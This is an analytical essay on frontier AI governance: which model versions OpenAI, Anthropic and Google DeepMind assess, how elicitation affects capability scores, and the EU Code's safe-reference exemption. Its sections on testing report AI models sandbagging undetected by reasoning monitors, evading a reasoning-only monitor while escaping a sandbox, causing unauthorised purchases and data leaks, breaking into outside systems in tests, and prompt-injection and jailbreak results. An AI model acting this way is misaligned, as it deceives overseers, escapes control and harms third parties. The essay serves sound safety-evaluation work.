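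Under a footnote in OpenAI's framework, if OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has found to be below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This exemption was broad in April 2025, when OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. It's much less useful now. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, designates Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the footnote doesn't exempt smaller models distilled from Astra.

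The framework also leaves out some risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from it in 2025, so a version that is better at manipulating people but no more capable in biology, cybersecurity or AI research doesn't trigger an assessment. OpenAI (2026) does cover manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets its duties under SB 53 and the Code. But it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing before release. A provider that followed this view would learn that a version was more manipulative only after people had started using it.

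OpenAI therefore has two frameworks with different scopes. Only the newer one depends on the law's compute thresholds, so a capable model trained with little computation could fall under the Preparedness Framework alone. The newer one covers models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model evades human oversight, "in some cases" internal ones. The Preparedness Framework can apply to an internal agent for any of its tracked risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its EU reports for its most capable models, which follows the Code's rules on updates.

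#### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. Two weeks after the announcement, it designated Astra as Critical under the old framework and described the stronger safeguards in a separate post. In early December, the April 2025 version still appeared to be the latest one published.

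OpenAI's practice now goes further than its framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

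These changes trigger assessment earlier. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would test a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts suggested a possible severe risk at that stage. A review before every move to internal use doesn't depend on such a forecast, so it would also catch a model that proved more dangerous than expected. But the November post describes current practice, and the September post sets out early guidelines. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the training guidelines, and until it publishes that framework, outsiders won't know which of these steps it considers binding.

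The table compares the two companies' published policies, leaving out OpenAI's more recent practice.

| Change | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned or distilled version | No separate rule; in the next Risk Report if publicly deployed as a model | Covered if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly |
| New tools or features | Earlier analysis only if the model becomes significantly more capable | Covered if existing reports no longer reasonably apply |
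| Internal use | Analysis within 30 days of finding significantly higher risk | Covers significant agents that substantially advance the frontier |
| Changed safeguards | Generally reported in the next Risk Report | Covered if the change is significant and existing reports no longer reasonably apply |

### Google DeepMind's trigger

Google DeepMind's approach is closer to EU law's distinction between models and versions. Under the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It assesses a later version of the model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Whether a fine-tuned version or a new tool needs a full assessment therefore depends on its effect on capability.

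The 2025 revision also extended Google DeepMind's safety reviews to some internal uses. Once a model reaches one of the framework's capability levels for AI research, the company reviews the case for safety before large-scale internal use, as well as before release. This review comes earlier than Anthropic's deadline of 30 days after a finding, but it covers only one type of risk, and a company can use a model extensively before the use counts as large-scale.

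"Materially" leaves as much to the company's judgement as "significantly" does in Anthropic's policy. The wording about a model's first external deployment also raises the question of whether releasing an experimental version counts, which had already caused trouble for Google in the spring of 2025.

### Two disputed releases in 2025

Two releases in spring 2025 exposed different weaknesses in these triggers. OpenAI decided GPT-4.1 wasn't advanced enough to need a system card, and Google treated the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as too preliminary to need a model card, its equivalent.

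#### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get one (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). In May, when the model came to ChatGPT, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, explained the decision further. He wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and wasn't more intelligent than o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model.

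Heidecke's argument is reasonable for a framework based on capability thresholds. If o3 is below a threshold and GPT-4.1 is weaker than o3 at every relevant task, GPT-4.1 must be below it too. But "intelligence" is only a general measure, and a less intelligent model could still be better at some of those tasks. GPT-4.1 could take in about a million tokens at once, far more than o3, which might help with a task such as searching a large program for flaws, even if o3 was better at reasoning about each flaw. A short table comparing the two models on dangerous tasks would have shown whether GPT-4.1 was weaker at all of them.

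The claim was harder to check on the day OpenAI released GPT-4.1 because outsiders couldn't yet compare the model with o3, which came out two days later. The current version of the Preparedness Framework is dated 15 April, one day after GPT-4.1's release, but even that version might not have required a system card. It covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release and commits OpenAI to publishing results only for "major deployments", but it defines neither term.

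The lack of a system card doesn't show that OpenAI failed to test GPT-4.1, and the company later published some of its safety results on a web page comparing its models. The framework separates the decision to assess a version from the decision to publish the assessment, and critics here could see only that OpenAI had decided not to publish.

#### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model, so nobody disputed that it was a frontier model. Google released it on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", and made it available to free users of the Gemini app within days. In early April, Google began selling developers access to a preview version. Google published its model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the first release.

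TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) gives Google's explanation, from Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team. She said that experimental releases let Google put a model out in a limited way and get feedback, and that it would publish the model card once the model was generally available. She said Google had already done safety testing, including adversarial testing. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

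An experimental label can justify a shorter report if only a few testers have access, but not once anyone can use the model, because attackers don't need the finished product. Users could also have made better decisions about the experimental version if they had known its limits. Doshi said that testing came first, so the dispute was about disclosure and not necessarily about safety, but for three weeks the public had only the company's word that the testing had been done.

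Anthropic's current wording refers to models the company has "publicly deployed", and OpenAI's refers to "any new or updated deployment". Neither has an exception for experimental releases, so both would cover a free experimental version. OpenAI could still argue that such a release wasn't a "major" deployment and needed no public report.

Reporting on a fixed schedule would have worked better for GPT-4.1 than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If OpenAI had published a report every six months on all its publicly deployed models, the report would have covered GPT-4.1 whether or not anyone called it a frontier model. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after release, which was more useful than a report months later would have been.

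### Reports on all of a company's models

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the clearest example of an assessment that covers a company's models together. Anthropic published the first in February 2026. Earlier that month, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised such a report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5.

A Risk Report covers Anthropic's "models and actions". For each model in scope, it must present test results and describe the safeguards in place. It then assesses each type of risk, the overall risk, and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also review noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report, and decisions to use powerful models internally that no Risk Report would otherwise have covered.

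Assessing the company as a whole catches problems that aren't specific to one model. In the incidents of July 2026, three Anthropic models broke into other organisations during tests. Separate assessments might have found that each model behaves badly under some conditions. Assessors looking at the company would also ask why its test environments gave all three access to real systems. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by cutting the computers used for frontier training off from the internet and monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools. These safeguards protect against whichever model the company is running, including checkpoints that will never have their own report.

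Outside assessors have also started to examine such company-wide systems. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI has brought in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its monitoring systems and safeguards as well as its models' alignment.

A report of this kind can also lose important details, and some versions may not appear in any report. Suppose Anthropic publishes one report on 31 March, with a coverage date of 1 March, and the next on 30 September, with a coverage date of 31 August. A version released on 2 March doesn't have to appear until September, almost seven months later. If Anthropic withdraws it in July, it doesn't have to appear in either report, because it wasn't on sale on either coverage date. The version would still normally have a system card, and a significantly more capable one would need its own analysis.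 But a modest update with weaker safeguards could be released and withdrawn without any Risk Report covering it.

Grouping models can also obscure differences between them. To avoid repetition, Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping. This works well when the models differ little in the risk being assessed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could share an analysis of manipulation, since the safeguards that separate them don't target it. But a shared conclusion about cyberattacks would be misleading, because Anthropic lifted the safeguards against them for Mythos. The policy requires evidence and safeguards for each model, so a careful reader could notice the difference if the report treats the two configurations as separate models.

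Anthropic can also remove details from the public version for legal, commercial, security or privacy reasons, though since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It must get an outside review only if the redactions are significant and the report covers a "highly capable" model, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, asks for one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably contributed to a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic could therefore publish a heavily redacted report on models well short of that level without a required outside review, although it says it is working towards making such reviews a regular practice.

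Anthropic accepted slower reporting in its July 2026 changes because it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards. It introduced the coverage date so that its staff wouldn't have to add very recent developments at short notice. It made the same trade-off in 2024, when it moved from three months to six. This makes most sense if system cards continue to give prompt information about each release, since a report published in September can't help anyone decide whether to use a model in April.

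### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) would go further and make the company, instead of the model, the main object of regulation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, they propose rules that apply to a developer because of its characteristics, such as its spending on AI research. They argue that thresholds based on training compute go out of date as developers find other ways to improve models. They also point out that some of the most serious risks come from a developer's internal work, which a rule triggered by a model's release takes effect too late to address.

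The proposal would remove several of the boundary disputes described earlier. A regulator could ask how OpenAI had contained its escaped research model without first deciding whether that model was legally new or a version of an existing one. Companies A and B in the earlier example, which used equally strong models internally, would have the same duties. A developer also couldn't avoid an assessment by calling a release experimental or a model not quite frontier.

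Anthropic similarly recommends that third parties oversee frontier developers, decide which of them must analyse their risks, and judge whether their arguments for safety are adequate. It adds that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that a developer wouldn't need a new one for each release, and that the rules should spare small developers unnecessary work. Anthropic would benefit from fewer separate assessments, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but doesn't make the argument wrong.

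SB 53 already combines duties that concern the whole company, such as reporting on internal use, with duties that concern a particular model, such as the transparency report.

A rule based only on company size would miss dangerous models from small companies. Someone who removes the refusals from a powerful downloadable model may have no revenue and almost no research budget. Large companies could also try to avoid the rule by dividing their work among subsidiaries, so it would have to count related companies together. Dividing responsibilities among related companies is already an ordinary corporate arrangement. Blockport reports that OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for OpenAI's EU duties and OpenAI OpCo LLC for its duties in California.

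Even a regulator that supervised the whole company would need to know about versions. Suppose a company judges its overall cyber risk acceptable because only 50 vetted customers can use a version with reduced safeguards. If it later offers that version to 50,000 customers, its research budget, security practices and internal oversight may stay the same, but the reason for accepting the risk no longer holds. So although company-wide duties are best for security, internal use and test environments, release decisions still need an assessment of the version and who will have access to it.

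## Testing the selected versions at full capability

After choosing which versions to assess, a developer has to decide how much effort to put into drawing out their full capabilities, which is called elicitation. A test at default settings measures what an ordinary customer gets. An attacker may give the same version better tools, more time and many more attempts, so a developer that wants to rule out a danger has to test it with similar help.

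### Why one version can stand in for many

The case for testing only a few versions is the one behind OpenAI's decision on GPT-4.1: if the stronger model is below a danger threshold, the weaker one must be too. For all of a model's versions, that gives

capability of any other version ≤ capability of the strongest version < danger threshold.

The strongest version here means the strongest that anyone could realistically obtain, even if the developer doesn't sell it.

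A test of the strongest version can cover the weaker ones only if the strongest version is below the threshold. If it is above, the developer still doesn't know whether the others are too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry, but below High for AI self-improvement. The self-improvement result could therefore cover Astra's weaker versions. For cybersecurity, OpenAI has to rely on safeguards and on limiting who gets which version, and both need separate tests.

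A score just below the threshold isn't enough for a version to pass. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could reveal more capability. Under the Code, a provider must add a safety margin that allows for this, but the Code has no method for estimating how large the gain could be. For example, if the threshold on a test is 80% and better elicitation could plausibly add ten points, a version that scores 72% hasn't passed.

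### Where the argument breaks down

As with "most advanced" in the Code, a developer has to judge "strongest" separately for each risk. OpenAI ran several biology tests on both the ordinary Astra and a helpful-only version, which refuses fewer requests. The helpful-only version did worse at predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function (0.35 against 0.40) and better at a prediction task about viruses and cells (0.45 against 0.42). These gaps are small and could be chance. Still, a developer that tested only the helpful-only version, assuming it was more capable, would have reported the lower protein score.

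Specialised versions are a bigger problem. A small model fine-tuned for coding may be worse than the flagship at almost everything but better at writing exploits. The flagship's cyber score would then not be an upper limit for the coding model, so the developer would need to run at least a short set of cyber tests on it. A newer generation can also score lower than an older one on some tests. Astra got the highest scores that SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, had recorded on two virology tests, but it scored 61.6% on another biology test, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%.

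The inequality also doesn't cover tendencies, meaning what a model is inclined to do. OpenAI put four models into simulated workplaces and counted how often they caused harm nobody had asked for, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. Luna, Terra and Sol are the GPT-5.6 tiers, from lowest to highest.

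| Misaligned outcomes | Luna | Terra | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without confirmation policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With confirmation policy (the default for users) | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra is the most capable of the four and behaved best. Among the other three, the middle tier behaved best, and whether Luna or Sol came last depended on the policy. A rule such as "test the strongest and the rest will be safer" would not have predicted this. The overall rates also hide differences between types of misbehaviour. The policy reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it).

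A test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident supports the same conclusion. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target. At maximum effort and without production safeguards, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. (OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test, perhaps because that figure covers other effort settings.) OpenAI cautions that zero attacks on two planted services is limited evidence about anything else.

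A lower effort setting can be more worrying than the highest one. When OpenAI secretly instructed Astra to escape a sandbox during a coding task, Astra was better at evading a monitor that read only its reasoning at low effort than at high effort, where it wrote more and was more likely to reveal the hidden task. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every successful attempt. The difference between effort settings is a good reason for a provider worried about loss of control to include a low-effort run in its test plan.

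### How far one model's results can move

The clearest recent measurement of how settings can affect a model's performance comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. The puzzles don't test dangerous capabilities, but the non-profit that runs them tested the same model at six effort levels with two different harnesses (the software that connects the model to the test, a simple form of scaffolding). Developers rarely do this in public for their tests of dangerous capabilities.

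With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models: it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
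|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three with the Provider Adapter. The effect of one setting therefore depends on another, and a tester who varies settings one at a time from a poor starting point can miss most of what the model can do. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

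More effort didn't always help, either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes gains as typically leveling off with more thinking time, but with the Standard harness Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. The difference of a point or two at the top of the adapter column may be noise. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting under both harnesses, so cost wouldn't have been a good reason to avoid it.

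Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and 62.7% is the right score for that. A provider checking whether a model stays below a danger threshold should use 99.9%, because customers can switch on the features that produced it. TNW admits that its launch coverage wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

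Sol's low score had a similar explanation. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that Sol, with the same weights, scored three times as high when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. If ARC-AGI-3 had been a test of dangerous capability, the official score would have seriously understated the capability of a model that was already in use.

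There is some evidence that elicitation also affects the results of real danger tests. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 hacking challenges in sandboxes without public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, its top "Ultra" setting and up to 64 sub-agents, and it broke into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. An attack on a browser took 29 hours, plus another 12 to adapt it to the official release, which had some protections the first build lacked. The targets differed, so elicitation may not explain the whole difference in results. But the Critical threshold refers to hardened systems, and a tester who had stopped the browser run after a day would have recorded a failure.

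### How much elicitation the Code requires

Samwald and colleagues set two minimum standards for elicitation in Appendix 3.2 of the Code. The provider must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario. Its elicitation must also match how people are expected to use the model, including the scaffolding and tools in products the provider plans or is considering. If the provider knows how others have built similar models into products and can't rule out that its own model will be used the same way, its elicitation must match that use too.

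The standard for misuse actors means that "full capability" varies with the scenario. For a lone amateur, a jailbroken chat version with web search might be the right version to test. For a well-funded criminal group, the provider should assume custom scaffolding, fine-tuning and thousands of attempts. The Code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded these actors are. However, its rules on protecting weights from theft describe an attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A provider could reasonably borrow that description, although it was written for a different purpose.

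The expected-use standard would have settled the ARC-AGI-3 question, because it requires a provider that sells a way to retain reasoning between requests to test with that feature on. A provider that released the model in March and added the feature in July should have tested with the feature in March if it was already considering adding it.

Appendix 3.2 also requires techniques that minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The strongest-version argument fails if that version hides its capabilities. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could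 not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

Astra was instructed to sandbag, and OpenAI doesn't report it doing so unprompted. The result still weakens any claim that a low score proves low capability, because one of the main checks on that claim no longer works well. A provider could widen its safety margin, but most people wouldn't think to allow for a drop as large as 16 points.

These standards apply to the full risk assessment. The Code also calls for tests at points during a model's life, but those can be automated and less thorough.

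### Testing with safeguards off and on

A refusal looks like a wrong answer to an automated grader. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, which is below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal and evasive answer as a success, and the score rose to 90%. In terms of questions, that corresponds to 38 right answers and 16 refusals:

- refusals count as failures: 38 ÷ 60 ≈ 63%
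- refusals left out: 38 ÷ (60 − 16) ≈ 86%
- refusals count as successes: (38 + 16) ÷ 60 = 90%

SecureBio uses the middle method, which assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest. That could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI's method gives an upper limit, which is safer when the aim is to rule out a danger. Testing the helpful-only version would replace the assumption with a measurement. OpenAI used that version for its tests of the Critical level in biology, but reports adjusted scores for the High level. This choice matters little here, because OpenAI treats Astra as High anyway, and this was the only one of the four High-level tests where the adjustment changed which side of the threshold Astra fell on.

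Safeguards need separate tests, on the version that has them. Tests on a helpful-only version can't show whether a filter works, and a filter's results on one version don't necessarily apply to another with different weights. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on Astra without the production classifiers, and notes that these tests measure only one layer of its defences.

Under Appendix 3.3, how thoroughly a provider must test its safeguards depends on how much its decision relies on them. A quick check may be enough if the model would be acceptable without safeguards. The tests should be extensive for Astra's cyber capabilities, because the safeguards are the main reason its release could be acceptable. The tests must include adversarial pressure, and the provider must consider whether anyone has already bypassed the safeguards and how likely they are to weaken over time.

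One of the tests on a version of Astra with its safeguards enabled came from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks on AI systems. It used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in a web page or file to take over an agent. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Allowing 15 attempts is more realistic than allowing one, since real attackers can usually try again. However, the attacks came from competitions held no later than April, months before Astra's release, so nobody had designed them for Astra, and attackers who can study the finished product may do better.

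### What evaluators must be able to use

Limited access to a model makes tests of it less reliable. Appendix 3.4 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires providers to give evaluation teams the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to the model's reasoning and internal workings. Teams also need enough computing power for long runs, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower scores. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, although developers often prepare releases on tighter schedules.

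Appendix 3.5 calls for independent outside evaluators in addition to the provider's own staff, with adequate access on similar terms. A provider can do without them if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer compared with one already accepted, or if the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. In the latter case, the provider must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

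Under Measure 3.5, outside evaluators get access after release to the most capable version of the model, its least protected counterpart, and the model's reasoning. The provider can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. For the least protected version, it may choose fewer evaluators and impose stricter security. That seems sensible, because a leaked account with access to a helpful-only Astra would be very valuable to an attacker.

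SecureBio's access to Astra comes close to this design. It received an ordinary and a helpful-only version, both pre-release checkpoints, plus two configurations with safeguards, so it could study capability and protection separately. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of whether Astra's behaviour as an agent could escape monitoring, and it attributes the limited depth of its analysis to a lack of time. It also found that summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from up to 80% of responses in long simulated cyberattacks, so evaluators who depend on those summaries could miss the behaviour they are looking for.

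### Worst-case testing of an open-weight model

A provider that publishes a model's weights has to consider more versions of it, because the provider's filters and account controls don't come with the download, and people can remove the model's refusals, add their own tools, or combine it with other models. The strongest attainable version is then the most capable one that a skilled outsider could build from the weights.

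OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts this reasoning, stating that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should test a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most harmful modified version itself.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this role using OpenAI's own training methods and made a version of gpt-oss that didn't refuse requests. They also trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as good as possible at biology, with a web browser, and at cybersecurity, with a computer terminal.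 They compared the results with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold.

In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one test, the released version refused every question and scored zero, while the fine-tuned version beat the estimated score of human experts. The fine-tuned version scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and led by a point on that one. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3.

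In cybersecurity, the training barely helped. The original model hadn't refused the cyber tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. On the hardest tests, simulated attacks on whole networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints.

OpenAI used a form of the strongest-version argument. It reasoned that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall and o3 was below High, so gpt-oss would be below High however somebody modified it. Its Safety Advisory Group agreed. The weakest step is assuming that OpenAI had found the strongest version. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, that their scaffolding was simple, and that more pre-training might have added dangerous knowledge. All three limitations would make the model look safer than it is.

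They also asked how much risk gpt-oss added to that from the open-weight models already available, and found that it added little. They didn't fine-tune the competing models, which therefore looked weaker than an attacker could have made them, so the comparison probably overstates the risk gpt-oss added. The finding of little added risk is therefore more secure than the finding that gpt-oss was below High, where the bias runs the other way.

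The researchers also studied leaving dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that stays with the weights. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. After removing refusals from both models, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had trained without this reduction, and found no clear loss of biological ability. Halving the data was a mild measure, so a stricter filter might still work.

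A provider can't reverse a decision to publish weights if elicitation improves later. After OpenAI found the two settings that tripled Sol's score, it could have restricted Sol if the new score had been alarming. It can't do that with gpt-oss. The Code partly accounts for this by listing delayed publication of the weights among its examples of safeguards. A provider can offer the model through an API first, see what people manage to do with it, and publish the weights later.

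A further weakness of comparing each release only with existing open models, Wallace and colleagues point out, is that a series of releases could each add very little but together take open-weight models past the danger threshold. A provider therefore has to test the worst-case version against the threshold itself as well as against competing models.

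## Exempting a version because a similar one was found safe

Outside evaluations take weeks, and a provider may release several nearly identical versions in a year. Appendix 2 of the Code therefore lets a provider skip some of the work for a version that is no more dangerous than one already accepted. The accepted version is the "safe reference model", and the new one is a "similarly safe or safer model". Samwald and colleagues apply both labels to one systemic risk at a time, so a version can qualify as similarly safe for manipulation but not for cyberattacks.

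### What makes a model a safe reference

A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. Either it was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The provider making the comparison knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards.
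3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

Providers automatically meet the second condition for their own models. They also meet it for any other model if they have everything they would need to assess it fully, including the weights. They may not meet it for a competitor's downloadable model, because a full assessment can also require details of the training data.

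The first condition also makes it harder to use a competitor's model. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, a few weeks after the Code came out. A competitor could use it as a reference only if OpenAI had completed the full assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report, and the competitor might have no way to find out whether OpenAI had done so. Most providers will probably compare new versions with their own earlier ones.

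The third condition covers all of the model's systemic risks, even though the label concerns only one. On a literal reading, serious doubts about a model's cyber risk would stop that model from being a reference for manipulation. The drafters may have meant only the risk in question, but a cautious provider would choose a reference model with no serious doubts about any of its systemic risks.

### When another version is similarly safe

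The new version also has to meet three conditions. First, after going through the Code's process for identifying risks, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the new version to cause the harm. A new version that lets a chat model control a computer would probably fail this condition, even if its test scores stayed the same.

Second, the new version must score no higher than the reference on any of the relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Without that margin, even an exact copy would usually fail, because chance would push at least one score above the reference's. The condition applies to each benchmark separately, so a version that scores five points lower on nine tests and five points higher on the tenth passes only if the provider can show that the increase is minor and doesn't materially raise the risk.

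The light-weight benchmarks must meet the Code's standards for full model evaluations, including those for elicitation, so a quick run at default settings wouldn't count. "Light-weight" presumably refers to the type of test, such as an automated set of questions instead of a human uplift study.

The provider should also elicit both versions' capabilities equally well. Two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, so a provider that used such settings only for the reference could make a more capable version look safer. A benchmark that is too easy can also hide a gain in capability, because even a much stronger version can score at most two points higher than a reference that scores 98%.

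Third, the two versions must have no known difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased. A version could fail this condition because it has weaker filters or new tools. It could also fail because of a change outside the model, such as having a hundred times as many users, even if its scores are the same.

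The provider must allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference. Appendix 2 doesn't specify how wide the margin must be.

### What the exemption removes and leaves

The exemption affects five duties, but the version doesn't have to qualify for the same risks in each case.

| Duty that no longer applies | When the exemption applies |
|---|---|
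| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | The version qualifies for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | The version qualifies for the risk in question |
| Updated Model Report every six months | The version qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | The version qualifies; the Code doesn't specify for how many risks |
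| Public summary of the provider's safety framework | All of the provider's models qualify |

The first two exemptions matter most. The six-monthly updates apply only to a provider's most capable models on the market, and the public summaries are required only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A provider with even one model that doesn't qualify keeps the duty to publish a summary of its framework, although the *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the exemption for both kinds of summary as if it depended on a single model.

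The provider still has to analyse the version's risks, run its own evaluations and decide whether the risks are acceptable. It must also monitor the version after release, report serious incidents and update the Model Report if something materially undermines the case for safety. In the Model Report, the provider has to explain how the reference and the new version each meet their three conditions, and why no outside evaluator took part.

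The AI Office doesn't approve the exemption in advance. It normally receives the Model Report by the time the version goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the comparison with the reference. The AI Office therefore might not see that comparison until three weeks after customers started using the version.

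### When the reference stops being safe

A reference can lose its status, for example after a serious incident or after better elicitation reveals that it is more capable than its provider thought. The provider then has six months either to find another reference for each version that relied on the old one or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped for those versions.

A provider can't use the six months to keep selling a version that has become too dangerous. Under the Code's general rules, a provider must act before proceeding if it finds a version's risks unacceptable or can foresee that they soon will be. The Code also lists a serious incident involving a similar model as a reason to update a Model Report, and its glossary counts safe reference models as similar models.

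The extra time is mainly for arranging the outside evaluation. The Code suggests 20 business days for a public call for evaluators and at least 20 more for most evaluations, or about two months in total. Six months is therefore generous, although several versions may need evaluating at once.

Finding a replacement reference could be much quicker, but it shouldn't help if the problem affects both versions. Suppose a new jailbreak works on both the reference and the version that relied on it. The provider could name an older model as the new reference, but the jailbreak would still be a reason to believe that the version's risk had increased.

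### Which versions to compare

The result of comparing two versions can depend on whether their safeguards are on or off. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5 with its safeguards on completed far fewer cyber tasks for an automated attacker than the older Opus 4.8. But with safeguards off, the same weights, called Mythos 5, were about ten times as successful as Opus 4.8 at exploiting Firefox flaws.

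If Opus 4.8 were the reference, Fable 5 would look much safer on the first test and much more dangerous on the second. The second comparison should decide, because the Code's elicitation standard requires testers to match what relevant attackers could get out of the model. Fable 5 would also have trouble meeting the third condition, since testers found a jailbreak within hours. Adding a filter to a stronger model therefore shouldn't be enough to qualify it for the exemption.

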